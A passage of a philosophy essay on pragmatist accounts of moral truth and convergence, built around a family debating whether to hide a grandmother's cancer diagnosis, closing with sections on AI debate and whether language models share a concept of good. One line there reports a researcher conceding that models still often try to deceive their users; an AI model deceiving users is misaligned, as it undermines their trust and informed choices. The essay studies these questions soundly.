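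Misak argues that moral beliefs do meet it. When people deliberate about what to do, they see themselves as answerable to reasons, thought experiments and their own experience, and they try to see things as others do. Someone who decided how to treat other people by tossing a coin or consulting an astrologer would not be leading a moral life. This is evidence about how moral deliberation seems to the people doing it. Misak grants that Bernard Williams, the British moral philosopher, may be right that ethical thought cannot be everything it seems, but she thinks philosophers should not be quick to conclude this about a practice in which everyone takes part.

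### What could change the niece's mind, or the uncle's

Suppose the niece and the uncle agree about the tumour and the three months but still disagree about whether the family may hide these facts. What could overturn either belief?

The niece might meet a woman who survived cancer, learned that her children had lied to her about it, and says she would do the same for them. She might remember that when her grandfather was dying, her grandmother would not let the doctor tell him. Or she might imagine breaking the news and notice that she has pictured herself at the centre of the scene, being honest.

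The uncle had assumed that hiding a diagnosis spares the patient fear. He might meet a patient who guessed the truth from her drugs and was afraid alone for months, pretending not to know so that her children wouldn't have to comfort her. He might find out that his mother has a sister she means to make up with some day. He might ask whether he would want his own sons to decide for him, and be surprised by how angry the idea makes him.

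None of these experiences would settle the question alone. But neither person could have chosen what they found, and each would then have to give up the belief or explain why what they found doesn't refute it.

The testimony also comes only from concealments that failed, because patients who never found out can't complain that their relatives lied. The uncle can say that this family will keep the secret better, and if he is right, his mother will never have the experience that would count against him. The niece can continue the inquiry by asking the patients who found out what they resent. If they resent the moment of discovery, a secret that is never discovered does no such harm. If they resent the months in which everybody around them was managing them, an undiscovered secret does the same harm without the patient learning of it. This question is better than the one she started with, which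 is usually a sign that an inquiry is making progress.

### Why the uncle has to listen

The uncle may reply that he doesn't care what other patients resent. Misak's 2000 book *Truth, Politics, Morality* argues that he has to, and *Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* sets out the argument in steps. Anyone who genuinely believes something cares whether it is true, and so has to expose it to reasons and evidence. Other people have reasons and evidence that the believer lacks, so she has to take their experience seriously. Misak concludes that a believer is committed to free speech, free association and democracy.

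Misak aims the argument at Carl Schmitt, a German fascist philosopher who rejected both objectivity in politics and the ideal of a pluralist society. Rorty held that there is no objective truth in politics, and Misak thinks this leaves a liberal with nothing to say to Schmitt except that liberals do things differently. She replies that Schmitt has beliefs about politics and asserts them, and so commits himself to defending them against whatever may count against them, including the experience of the people he wants to shut out. If he refuses, he is not treating his views as beliefs. The argument also works against anyone who would listen only to fellow citizens. *The pragmatist demos and the boundary problem* uses Misak's work to give general reasons for questioning political boundaries.

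The family has excluded the grandmother from its inquiry. Her experience matters most, but her relatives can't fully consult it without giving the secret away. Peirce urged philosophers, "Do not block the way of inquiry," and the uncle has largely blocked it. This does not prove that he is acting wrongly, since planning a surprise party also requires not consulting the guest. But he is cutting himself off from the best evidence, so he should be less sure that he is right.

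Critics have attacked most of the steps. Michael Bacon points to religious fundamentalists who care a great deal about truth and avoid talking to unbelievers because they think such talk leads away from it. Eva Erman and Niklas Möller imagine Professor Winifred, a brilliant chemist who always revises her beliefs in light of the best reasons she can find, but refuses to listen to antifeminists. She seems coherent. Misak replies that nobody has to talk with everyone all the time, and that we need not deliberate with a Schmittian who dismisses other people's experience. This is sensible, but it leaves each believer, including the fundamentalist, to judge whose experience she may ignore.

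The step from inquiry to democracy is weaker still. *Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* describes a King Philo who grants his subjects every freedom except the vote, deliberates with them at length, and changes his mind when they give him good reasons. He takes their experience as seriously as Misak could ask, but he is still an autocrat. Sleat (2013), in *Justification, pluralism and pragmatism*, objects more broadly that Misak gives too little weight to the problem pluralism poses for justifying liberal politics. These are objections to a theory of government. Moral inquiry needs only the earlier conclusion that a believer has to listen, and King Philo meets that requirement.

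*Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* also offers a route to that conclusion without any premise about truth, since anyone who has goals will do better with advice. This is a real argument, but it would not take the uncle as far as Misak wants. His goal is to spare his mother fear, and the advice he needs could include how to keep a secret on a cancer ward. He will ask whether he should have that goal only if somebody persuades him that he could be mistaken about it.

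The argument's weak point is the word "genuinely" in its opening step, which Kappner challenged with Peirce's example of the Assassins. If people can believe things fervently without caring about evidence, then so can Schmitt, and he does not contradict himself by refusing to listen. The argument then shows only that someone who wants moral beliefs that would hold up has to hear from the people those beliefs affect, and Schmitt can say that he does not want such beliefs. It won't convert him, but it does explain to everyone else why his method is a bad way to find out what is right.

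### Feelings that mislead

Peirce's broad notion of experience includes the niece's sense of injustice, but it also includes bigotry. A man whose parents taught him to despise a minority may feel a disgust at its members that forces itself on him as firmly as any perception. Peirce himself thought that our horror of incest is "simply felt", and that such feelings are our only grounds for moral judgment. He also thought that the prevailing sexual rules summed up the experience of the whole race, and a defender of laws against interracial marriage could have said the same. *Peirce's Prejudices against Hispanics and the Ethical Scope of His Philosophy* (Campos, 2014) argues that Peirce failed to live up to his own philosophy of sentiment and common sense, and that some of his reasoning was, at worst, prejudiced warmongering.

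Misak can count the bigot's disgust as an experience because Peirce thought experience fallible in every field. A straight stick looks bent in water, and we correct the mistake through further experience, such as pulling the stick out. The bigot could live next door to the people he despises, hear what his contempt does to them, or find out who taught it to him and why. If he avoids all this, he is practising the method of tenacity. Further experience works badly as a remedy where nearly everyone shares the disgust, because the community will treat testimony from the targets of the disgust as special pleading. Nothing in Peirce's definition of experience prevents that. This is exactly the case where Misak needs people to meet the requirement to listen, and where they are least likely to do so.

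Another difficulty is that experience comes already interpreted. The uncle and the niece read the grandmother's silence about her lump in opposite ways. Scientists also read results in the light of their theories, but those who disagree about a result can often agree on another experiment. Sometimes a family can do the same. The niece could propose that they ask the grandmother whether she would want her sister told in such a case, and she and the uncle could agree beforehand on what each answer would show. When people can't agree even on what would count as evidence, they have what philosophers call a deep epistemic disagreement, and Misak's argument gives them no procedure for resolving it.

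The hardest objection concerns explanation, and its best-known version is the philosopher Gilbert Harman's, from 1977. When an oncologist sees a shadow on a scan, the tumour is part of the best explanation of why she sees it. When the niece feels that hiding the news is a betrayal, we can explain her feeling by her upbringing, her love for her grandmother and perhaps some irritation with her uncle. The claim that the concealment really is wrong seems to add nothing to this explanation. This ought to worry Misak in particular, because she accepts Wiggins's view that the best explanation of agreement on a true belief will depend on the belief being true.

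The mathematical case gives her part of an answer. Peirce held that a proposition of pure mathematics is true if nobody could ever find a case in which it fails, whether or not any real thing corresponds to it. The woman looking for her fraction can be surprised without any physical object causing her surprise. We can still explain why she failed, and why everyone else who tries will fail, by saying that there is no such fraction. The moral parallel would be a group of people with very different upbringings who all found, after considering the same reasons, that they could no longer defend the concealment. Upbringing would then explain little of their agreement, and the reasons would explain more. One person's feeling, however strong, can't provide that kind of evidence.

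### Heney's defence

Diana Heney, a philosopher who shares Misak's reading of Peirce, answers some of these doubts in *Toward a Pragmatist Metaethics* (2016), where she defends moral inquiry as relying on working assumptions. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the two most important are that a moral judgment is either true or false and that some moral reality constrains it. People hold these assumptions fixed so that they can inquire at all, rather than establishing them by inquiry, much as Peirce came to treat convergence as a hope.

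Heney also defends moral feeling as a source of evidence. She holds that someone who feels outrage at a racist insult grasps part of social reality, and that insults are real even though they exist only among human beings. This is a good reply to the view that feelings are never about anything. But a follower of Harman could agree that the outrage responds to a real insult and humiliation, and still ask what the wrongness adds to them.

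Heney is more persuasive about correction. If the niece's "they may not" only expresses an attitude, the uncle can tell her that she spoke at a bad moment, but not that she was mistaken. Heney also uses an argument from the philosopher Cian Dorr about inference. Suppose the niece trusts the ward nurse's judgment and believes that if hiding the news is wrong, the nurse will refuse to help. She then decides that it is wrong and concludes that the nurse will refuse. This is ordinary reasoning if she has formed a belief. If she has only acquired a feeling, she has predicted what the nurse will do from a change in her own mood, which is wishful thinking. Since people reason this way all the time and it seems sensible, Heney concludes that moral judgments are beliefs. The argument shows how we treat moral judgments, so an error theorist like Mackie can accept all of it and still hold that those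 judgments are all false.

In Syndicate's *Experience, Moral Truths, and Principled Pragmatism*, a symposium on the book, Sabeen Ahmed asks what happens when people feel differently about a particular act. Israel hanged Adolf Eichmann for his part in the Holocaust, though the judges could have sent him to prison for life. Someone viscerally repelled by capital punishment will think the sentence unjust, while most people may think it just. If the community's judgment decides the matter, Ahmed sees no clear way for a lone dissenter to bring about moral progress.

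Heney replies that truth is "group work", but that not all communities are reliable and that insular ones have difficulty talking to each other. She recommends learning from the friction between people whose lives differ, as the American reformer Jane Addams did at Hull House. This doesn't settle whether Eichmann should have been hanged. But Ahmed's worry applies to majority opinion, and the end-of-inquiry account gives that no special authority. The dissenter's repulsion is one of the experiences that a true belief about the death sentence would have to withstand, even if she is the only person who feels it.

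### What has to be granted

Moral inquiry requires two assumptions. The first is that something can count as evidence because it compels us, even if it does not come through the senses and may mislead us. Philosophers who reject this assumption for ethics need to explain why mathematicians may rely on it. The second is that people can learn through further experience which of their compulsions to distrust. Nobody has proved this in general, but some cases support it, such as a man who moves next door to people he despises and stops despising them.

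Peirce's hope that a question has an answer has to extend to ethics. In 1902 he wrote that we can see grounds for hope that debate about morals will bring the parties into complete agreement, whatever may be the case with taste. If it did not, he thought, we could say only that people have different aims, and it would be "monstrous" for either side to call the other's moral judgments bad. Misak reads this as an instance of Peirce's general view that bivalence is only a hope. She expects the hope to fail more often for moral questions than for chemical ones, but less often than for matters of taste.

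The niece can therefore inquire without assuming that every moral question about her grandmother has an answer. There might be no answer to whether the family may stay silent when her grandmother has never asked. The niece could still find an answer to a related question, such as whether they may keep calling it only a lump if her grandmother does ask.

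## How does the pragmatist view differ from moral realism and constructivism?

Suppose the niece is right that it is wrong for her family to hide the diagnosis, and that her belief would survive inquiry, however long it continued. Would the belief survive because it is true, or is it true because it would survive? Philosophers call this a Euthyphro question, after Plato's dialogue in which Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them.

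A moral realist says that inquiry would sustain the belief because it is true. The concealment is already wrong, and people who inquire well enough will probably notice. But if its wrongness doesn't depend on what anyone would conclude, the realist has to accept that people might inquire as well as anyone could and never notice.

A constructivist says that a moral belief is true because the right procedure would yield it. On this view the right procedure can't miss the truth, but the constructivist must explain what makes it the right one. She can't say that it is good at discovering what is morally wrong, because she thinks there are no moral truths independent of the procedure.

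### Why Peirceans won't choose

William James refused the choice most bluntly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing that we can call an idea useful because it is true or true because it is useful, and that both phrases "mean exactly the same thing". This can't be right, since some falsehoods are useful, perhaps including the family's story about a harmless lump.

Peirceans have a better reason. By Peirce's maxim, our idea of truth is our idea of what to expect if a belief is true. If we expect the same of a true belief as of one that would survive all inquiry, then no experience could show whether a belief's truth explains its survival or the reverse. Misak also offers the connection between truth and inquiry as an elucidation, not a definition, so she doesn't have to say that surviving inquiry makes a belief true.

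However, Misak's remarks about explanation sound like realism. She follows Wiggins in holding that agreement counts towards truth only if the fact itself explains it. For example, her belief that the Covid virus was rare in Lethbridge, Alberta, on a certain day in July 2020 is aimed at truth if she holds it because the virus was rare there, but is closer to wishful thinking if she holds it because she wanted to visit her parents there. She treats moral beliefs the same way. The best explanation of her belief that the police officer Derek Chauvin acted cruelly in kneeling on George Floyd's neck until he died is that he did act cruelly.

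But Misak denies that this commits her to ethical facts in the world, and a realist will reply that the two claims are inconsistent. A Peircean could answer that "because it was cruel" is short for the reasons an inquirer would give, such as that Floyd was helpless and that Chauvin did not stop. On this view, if all those reasons turned out to be bad, no further fact of cruelty would remain. This answer works better for "cruel", which partly describes what Chauvin did, than for "wrong", the word the niece needs.

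Scholars disagree about Peirce himself along similar lines. Legg defends him against critics who find him too realist and those who find him not realist enough. Robert Lane argues that reality explains the convergence Peirce described, a reading that Syndicate's *Peirce on Realism and Idealism* calls controversial.

A moral realist thinks a moral belief could withstand every reason and experience that anyone could ever bring against it and still be false. A Peircean pragmatist thinks nobody can say what it would mean for such a belief to be false. Peirceans disagree with constructivists about methods. A constructivist specifies a procedure whose result determines what is true, whereas a Peircean expects inquirers to find faults in their methods and change them as they go.

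### Putnam's ideal conditions

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that a true statement is one that people could justify under ideal conditions, whatever anyone actually believes. He compared these conditions to the frictionless surfaces of physics, which nobody can make.

Many readers attributed this view to Peirce and Putnam, but Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, thinks they were probably mistaken about both. Putnam wrote in 1990 that he had never imagined one set of conditions ideal for answering every question. For example, the ideal conditions for finding out whether there is a chair in his study are to be in the study with the light on, sober, clear-headed and with good eyesight.

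Such a list is much harder to write for a moral question. The niece might say a good judge of the concealment must have sat with dying patients, while the uncle might say she must have looked after a parent. Both suggestions already express a moral opinion about whose perspective matters. Putnam faced a general version of this difficulty. To say what the ideal conditions are, and whether we have reached them, we need either a God's-eye view, which he thought nobody could have, or our present theories, which would make the argument circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as part of the reason he abandoned the account.

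Wright shows that Putnam's formula commits the conditional fallacy, as some versions of Peirce's account do. Suppose the claim "Grandma suspects nothing" is true. The ideal way to check it would include a frank talk with her about her health, which would make her suspicious. Anyone who checked it this way would find it false. Putnam's formula makes the claim's truth now depend on what such a person would conclude, so it wrongly implies that Grandma already suspects something.

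Wright repairs the formula by weakening it to a conditional: if someone appraised the claim under good conditions, it would then be true exactly when she believed it. This doesn't settle what the grandmother suspects while nobody is asking her. It also allows for truths that we can no longer establish. In 1994, after giving up his earlier account, Putnam discussed Lizzie Borden, whom many people suspected of killing her parents. He said that if the sentence "Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe" is true, it is true simply because she did it, even if we can never establish that she did. Wright can agree, because a witness in the house would have been well placed to judge.

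This handles lost facts better than Peirce's account does, but it no longer connects truth with what inquiry would reach if it continued from here. Wright adds that people must be able to spell out the good conditions. If "good conditions" means only "whatever it takes to get the answer right", even the most extreme realist could accept the formula. We can spell out the conditions for the chair, but nobody has done so for the concealment.

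### Agreement among everyone affected

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) accepted that the two cases differ. He called truth "justification-transcendent" and moral rightness "justification-immanent", as Strydom (2018) explains in *On Habermas's differentiation of rightness from truth*. However well people justify a claim about a tumour to each other, they may still be mistaken, because the tumour may not be as they think. For Habermas, moral rightness doesn't depend on an independent fact of this kind. A norm is right if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion that meets certain conditions. He therefore gives the constructivist answer to the Euthyphro question for moral rightness, but not for claims about tumours.

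Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists some of the conditions. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, question or introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. Speakers must also be sincere. In the 1996 version of Habermas's principle, a norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept the foreseeable consequences of people generally following it.

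This helps the niece. Her relatives can't discuss this concealment with her grandmother without ending it, but people can openly discuss the general norm "families may hide a terminal diagnosis from someone who hasn't asked", and everyone who might one day be the patient can have a say. Her grandmother could have joined in ten years ago, and perhaps she once said something at another family's funeral that shows what she would have accepted.

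Habermas never settled how his principles support one another. At first he derived the general requirement of agreement from the principle about consequences, and later he reversed the order. A more basic objection comes from the Euthyphro question. If everyone would reject the norm because being managed for months is humiliating, then the humiliation seems to make the concealment wrong, and their agreement only confirms it. Habermas could reply that humiliation counts against a norm only because it matters to the people who must live under it, and that they find out how much it matters by discussing it.

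The word "foreseeable" separates him from the Peircean. Suppose everyone accepts the norm after a faultless discussion, and a generation later people learn that it has harmed patients in a way nobody could have predicted. As worded, his principle implies that the norm was valid until then. A Peircean would say that the belief that families may do this had been false all along.

### Solidarity and progress

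Rorty saw no need to answer the Euthyphro question because he did not think inquiry aims at truth. He thought it was better understood as seeking solidarity, meaning agreement within a community that its members can keep widening. He once described truth as "what our peers will, *ceteris paribus*, let us get away with saying", and later admitted that this was provocative. He still accepted a few everyday uses of "true", including a cautionary one, as when we say that a claim is justified but might not be true.

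The philosopher Huw Price argues that this leaves too little. If the uncle and the niece are both sincere, and each has good reasons by their own standards, neither has broken the rules against saying what you don't believe and saying what you can't support. Unless there is also a norm of truth, which at least one of them must be violating, they have no reason to treat their difference as something to resolve. Price says that such differences of opinion "would simply slide past one another". Rorty could say that the two have to resolve it anyway because they share a family. That is true of them, but it doesn't explain why people who could easily leave each other alone should resolve their disagreements.

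Rorty later softened his position. In a 2000 reply to the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg, which Misak quotes, he called it a mistake to have denied "that true statements get things right".

The philosopher Philip Kitcher accepts moral truth but defines it in terms of moral progress. His *Précis of The Ethical Project* (2012) describes ethics as something people have been working out together for most of our species' history. Our ancestors could live in groups because they were able to adjust their wishes to those of others, but they often failed to, and fights followed. The first rules, such as commands to share and not to be violent, were remedies for these failures. For Kitcher, ethics makes progress when it remedies such failures better. A rule counts as true if people would adopt it through a progressive change and, because it works, keep it through an endless series of further progressive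 changes.

Kitcher's best evidence is the story of John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker whose employer asked him to write a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. Woolman wrote it, felt uneasy, and spent most of his adult life campaigning against slavery. Kitcher compares this with Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays, which began when he saw a screen glow. Thousands of Woolman's contemporaries did similar things every day without unease, and Kitcher can find no plausible account of how Woolman perceived that slavery was wrong when they did not. Woolman's journal records years of argument with other Christians about their duties. It describes no enslaved person in any detail, which weakens a possible realist reply that Woolman noticed the woman herself, whom everyone else had overlooked. Rottschaefer (2012) argues that a modest moral realism still helps to explain why such changes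 were progress.

Smith's main objection in *Function and Truth in Ethics* is to Kitcher's account of what ethics is for. If ethics serves to remedy only those failures that would interfere with cooperation, then "it is good to relieve pain, wherever it occurs" is false, because people can cooperate well while ignoring a great deal of pain, especially that of animals. Likewise, the equality of men and women would be true only to the extent that treating women worse would disrupt cooperation. Kitcher would then have no objection to a family that hides the diagnosis without disrupting cooperation. He might answer that the relatives are responding to wishes they have only imagined, but that failure doesn't interfere with cooperation, so his answer requires ethics to be for more than cooperation. The review of *The Ethical Project* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also questions whether replacing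 moral truth with success in a natural function involves a sleight of hand.

Kitcher's and Peirce's formulas both concern what would last indefinitely. But Kitcher's rules have to last through changes that help ethics serve its function better, while a Peircean belief has to withstand every kind of objection, including objections to Kitcher's account of that function.

### One truth or several

Habermas separates rightness from truth, which raises the question of whether "true" means the same in ethics as elsewhere. Truth pluralists such as Wright and the American philosopher Michael Lynch say it may not. Wright and a co-author suggest that a claim about ordinary objects may be true by corresponding to reality, and an arithmetical claim by cohering with the axioms. For ethics, Wright proposes superassertibility, which requires a warrant that would survive any improvement in our information.

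Besides her worry that people will treat only correspondence as real truth, Misak has two objections to pluralism. First, pluralists posit several concepts of truth to deal with what is really a difference in how we find things out. Second, they need an inventory of the properties that make each kind of claim true, and Mackie thought that some of these, including the ethical ones, would be very strange.

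Her alternative goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher of the 1920s, who thought that each science has to work out what is true in its own domain but not what truth is. We check a scan and a moral belief in different ways, but calling either one true means that it would stand up. One of the marks of truth that Wiggins lists supports her view: any two true beliefs are also true together. If it is true that the grandmother has lung cancer and true that her family may not hide it, then "she has lung cancer and they may not hide it" is also true. A pluralist has to say which kind of truth the whole sentence has. The pluralist could say that there is also a general kind of truth, which the sentence has because each half is true in its own way, but that comes close to conceding that there is one concept of truth.

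Misak also concedes that a belief has to satisfy the marks of truth in whatever way suits its kind, and a pluralist may feel that this is what pluralism meant. The dispute has little practical effect for the niece, since Wright and Misak would both have her look for reasons that could defeat her belief. It matters more for how she answers someone who says her belief is true only in the second-rate way that moral beliefs can be.

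Like Peirce, Misak allows that some moral questions may have no answer. She imagines having $1,000 to give away. There may be no truth about whether she should choose Oxfam, the local food bank or Doctors Without Borders, though it is true that she should choose one of them over a white supremacist group.

### What a debate's verdict would be

Suppose two AI systems debate whether the family may hide the diagnosis, and the judge decides the family may not. A year later, a hospice nurse offers a reason that neither system had raised. The systems debate again, and this time the judge decides the family may.

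If two AI debates reach conflicting verdicts on a moral question, a realist will say that one of them is false. Both are evidence, like two conflicting laboratory results, but without ground truth nobody can check how reliable such debates are. On the realist view, the second verdict might be wrong even if nobody ever reversed it.

For a constructivist, either verdict could settle the matter if the debate was the right procedure. Neither debate met Habermas's conditions. The grandmother took no part, and he requires speakers to assert only what they believe, whereas experimenters usually assign the systems their sides. If a debate did meet the conditions, a constructivist could treat its result as the answer, and would suspect that any later reversal came from a breach of the rules or a change in circumstances. Someone who simply declared that whatever wins a debate is right would need a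 reason for choosing that procedure over others, and winning a debate about that choice would prove nothing to anyone who doubted that debate was the right procedure.

A Peircean treats both verdicts as provisional. If the nurse's reason would hold up, the first verdict was false from the start, and the second may fail in the same way. The realist would agree, and both would keep looking for objections. But the Peircean, unlike the realist, thinks a verdict can be wrong only if some reason or experience would overturn it. Someone who says that a verdict might be wrong, but can't imagine anything that would count against it, has not raised what Peirce would call a real doubt.

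The family still has to act within three months. On the Peircean view, they can follow the verdict and still treat the question as open, and whoever runs the debates should record the reasons so that the next nurse can respond to them. Kitcher thinks ethics has no experts, so he would see the verdict as a proposal for people to try living by. Rorty would ask who else it could persuade.

AI researchers who call themselves pragmatists don't necessarily follow Peirce. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, follow Rorty in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They write that a pragmatist asks whether a proposition is useful for some purpose, not whether it is true, and that in their view "nothing rests on the rational convergence of scientific conversation". In their theory, people who call a norm moral are claiming that it is exceptionally important and applies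 very widely. A debate's moral verdict would then be neither true nor false, and we would ask instead whether a community does well to adopt it.

This suits Leibo and colleagues' subject fairly well. Under maritime law, the authorities can arrest a ship and claimants can sue it in court, because its owners may be far away and hard to find. Nobody needs to discover whether the ship was a person all along. Leibo and colleagues think societies could give some AI systems a similar status. The approach suits the grandmother case less well, because the uncle can say that the lie is useful.

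Ramsey saw the problem with stopping there. On a pragmatist account, he wrote, a man who believes in hell avoids whatever would get him thrown into it. This is useful if it saves him from hell, but if there is no such place, he has only wasted chances to enjoy himself. Whether the lie is useful to the grandmother also depends on the facts, in this case what she would do if she knew she had only three months left, and the uncle could be wrong about that.

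## Would moral inquiry converge if it went on long enough?

Suppose the uncle and the niece find out everything about how the grandmother would react, and then keep arguing for as long as they like. Arguing longer won't by itself lead them to a true answer. Each new reason might revive the view that the last one defeated, so they go back and forth forever. Or they might settle on an answer that depends on where they began.

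Suppose two copies of the family hear from different people first. One starts with a woman who found out late and felt betrayed, and afterwards it treats contented patients as people who don't know what they missed. The other starts with a man who is glad his children kept quiet, and afterwards it treats angry patients as really angry about dying. Both families keep listening and can give a reason for everything they conclude, but they end up with stable beliefs that contradict each other.

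On the end-of-inquiry account, the two beliefs cannot both be true, because a true belief would have to hold up in both families. The account therefore requires different inquirers to converge on the same answer. The answer also can't be path-dependent, so the order in which people met the reasons must not affect it. If inquiry never settles a question, or settles it differently for different families, a Peircean has no answer to call true. When families disagree, a realist can still say that one of them has missed the fact.

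### Agreement without a fact behind it

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams allowed that human beings might one day share a single ethical outlook, but he asked what would explain it. He thought that in science people can coherently hope for agreement that comes about because the answer represents how things are. Astronomers, for example, agree about the speed of light because light has that speed. He saw no such hope for ethics. If everyone came to agree about hiding diagnoses from patients, people's needs and the institutions they live under would explain the agreement.

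Williams used "how things are" strictly, to mean a description of the world that investigators very unlike us could also reach, because it depends as little as possible on our own senses and concerns. It would include mass but not betrayal. A pragmatist could reject this test, since Peirce asked only that a belief answer to reasons and experience. But Peirce's inquirers need not be human, and it is unclear whether creatures who raise no young and don't fear death would agree with the niece. They could work out that human patients resent being managed, but to see this as a reason against the lie, they would have to share some of our concerns or at least imagine having them. Williams thought that words like "cruel" and "treacherous" make sense only to people who can do that.

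He also thought that reflection can make people lose moral knowledge. Members of a close traditional society may know that an act was treacherous. Once they start asking where their idea of treachery came from, they may stop using it and so lose that knowledge. Similarly, the uncle in the grandmother's family may be right that telling his mother would be unfilial, and his grandchildren may still drop the word without anyone having refuted him. A Peircean can say that his belief is still true if nobody who kept the word would ever overturn it. But few people may still hold the belief by then, and its truth doesn't tell the grandchildren what to do.

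### Several equally good end points

Even if inquiry always settled people's beliefs, it might settle them in more than one way. Legg quotes Quine, who doubted that all the sensory evidence we will ever have, "even unto eternity", would fit one theory better than all others. Quine was writing about science, where experiments constrain theories more tightly than any evidence does in ethics.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill develop the worry for ethics in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They think that, even in reasonably good conditions, most people with power are unlikely to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be moved to act on it. Part of their case concerns motives. People may avoid learning about demanding duties, or accept them and do nothing, as many do about giving to charity. This doesn't trouble a Peircean, for whom a moral belief can be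 true however many people ignore it, but the rest of their case does, because it concerns what people would come to believe.

People with very different outlooks already agree that health and wealth are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill attribute much of this agreement to such things being useful whatever else one wants. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure diseases. But if they could redesign lives completely, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, and the second might see little value in that. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to walking. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together, whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction will have put them far apart.

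They picture moral reflection as at least partly a random walk. Suppose two people start together on a line and take random steps left or right, with a typical length of 1. After *n* steps, the typical gap between them is √(2*n*), which is about 141 after 10,000 steps and keeps growing. Now suppose that before every step each of them drifts a tenth of the way back towards one fixed point. The gap then levels off at about 3, however long they walk. So whether people's moral views stay close together depends on whether reasons and experience exert a pull of this kind, and whether they pull everyone towards the same place, not on how long inquiry lasts.

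Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that moral views would converge, because ethics has many "free parameters", choices that anyone with a complete moral view must make and that nothing seems to settle. Two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted only the greatest total of pleasure, would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. Reflection also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give initial intuitions relative to a theory's simplicity.

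This argument is weaker against the niece's case than against a complete moral theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill make it assuming there are no mind-independent moral facts. If such facts exist, they think people are more likely to reach the same correct beliefs, though less likely to act on them. They also require agreement on fine details, because they think only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the available value. The niece's case requires much less agreement. Two people could disagree forever about which experiences are best and still agree that a family may not lie to a woman who asks what is wrong with her.

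### Nothing else to think

Wiggins tried to show how the truth of a belief could explain why people agree on it without acting on their senses. People agree that 7 + 5 = 12 partly because they learned it at school. But we can also go through the counting and show that there is nothing else to think, which both explains and justifies the agreement. Wiggins held that some moral beliefs are like this, such as the belief that slavery is unjust. He thought that someone who knows what slavery is, and considers it from a standpoint that other people could share, will have nothing else to think. She can still refuse to condemn it, but Wiggins thought that she would then be abandoning the shared standpoint, not giving a rival answer from within it.

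It is hard to get from "we can find nothing else to think" to "there is nothing else to think". Counting rules out every answer except 12. But Aristotle, who lived among slaves, did find something else to think about slavery, namely that some people are slaves by nature. Wiggins can reply that Aristotle was wrong about those people. But the uncle might also say that there is nothing else to think about a dying mother, and mean only that nobody in his village has thought anything else. Saying there is nothing else to think becomes good evidence when people brought up to think otherwise have tried to defend the alternative and failed. The belief that slavery is wrong comes close to passing this test, but the belief about the grandmother so far does not. Wiggins did not expect every practical question to have only one answer that reason allows.

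### What the record of moral change shows

Changing views about slavery are part of a longer record that encourages optimists. Moorhouse and MacAskill list other changes, in views about civil rights, democracy, women and sex, and add that most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have looked bizarre two centuries ago. But they give several reasons not to read too much into this. People brought up with modern values will think that history has been moving in the right direction. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic. Liberal values may simply suit post-industrial economies, in which case they could fade when the economy changes again. Some of the agreement also came about under pressure, which resembles what Peirce called the method of authority. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy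 in 1890, when the American government was pressing the Church to end the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Doctors' answers to the niece's question have also changed. In 1961, Donald Oken reported that 90% of the doctors he had surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In 1979, Dennis Novack and colleagues reported giving the same questionnaire to the staff of an American university hospital, where 97% of those who replied preferred to tell. This reversal would help a Peircean only if it happened because doctors listened to patients and found that they could no longer defend the old practice. There are other possible explanations. Treatment had improved, so doctors may have changed their minds about how the news would affect patients, not about what they owed them. Lawsuits over informed consent may also have made silence risky.

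Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that many past reforms succeeded because the people who suffered spoke up for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter some 200 million of them a day. A grandmother who has been lied to can't protest either if she believes the lie.

### Have AI models found a shared concept of good?

A more direct argument for convergence comes from AI research. In *Dialogue*, a 2026 conversation, the AI safety researcher known as Davidad claims that capable language models have grasped the "natural abstraction" of Good. A natural abstraction is, roughly, a concept that very different minds would all arrive at because it fits the world so well. He says this happened somewhere between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and that the newer models no longer merely mirror human values. He argues that the most efficient way to build a capable system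 involves having it learn nearly every human concept and correct each one by finding more coherent explanations. If he is right, minds quite unlike ours are converging in ethics, which is close to what Williams said nobody could hope for.

Davidad's evidence is hard for anyone else to check. He says that question-and-answer tests do not capture the abstraction at all, but that people who have spent more than a thousand hours talking to models can get a good sense of a new one in about two hours. His own confidence returned through such conversations, and he admits that this should make some readers very suspicious. He also concedes that models still often try to deceive their users, and compares them to a student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in the exam.

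His interlocutor in *Dialogue* thinks neither humans nor models have discovered any such abstraction. He finds that models give contradictory answers depending on how people prompt them, and suspects each user draws out answers that resemble the user. The two also disagreed about abortion. Davidad thinks a fetus's moral weight becomes extremely high once it could survive outside the womb, while his interlocutor doesn't think this threshold makes much sense as a moral criterion. Even if models agreed, Williams's question would remain, because developers train them on much of the same human writing.

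### Path-dependent, or only expensive?

Debating systems could consider far more reasons than any family, but this helps only if considering more reasons makes their conclusions converge. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out how a developer might argue that an AI system trained through debate is safe. They restricted their sketch to questions about AI research that involve no value judgments. Wei Dai, who has written for years about the difficulty philosophy poses for AI safety, still raised philosophy with them in a public exchange.

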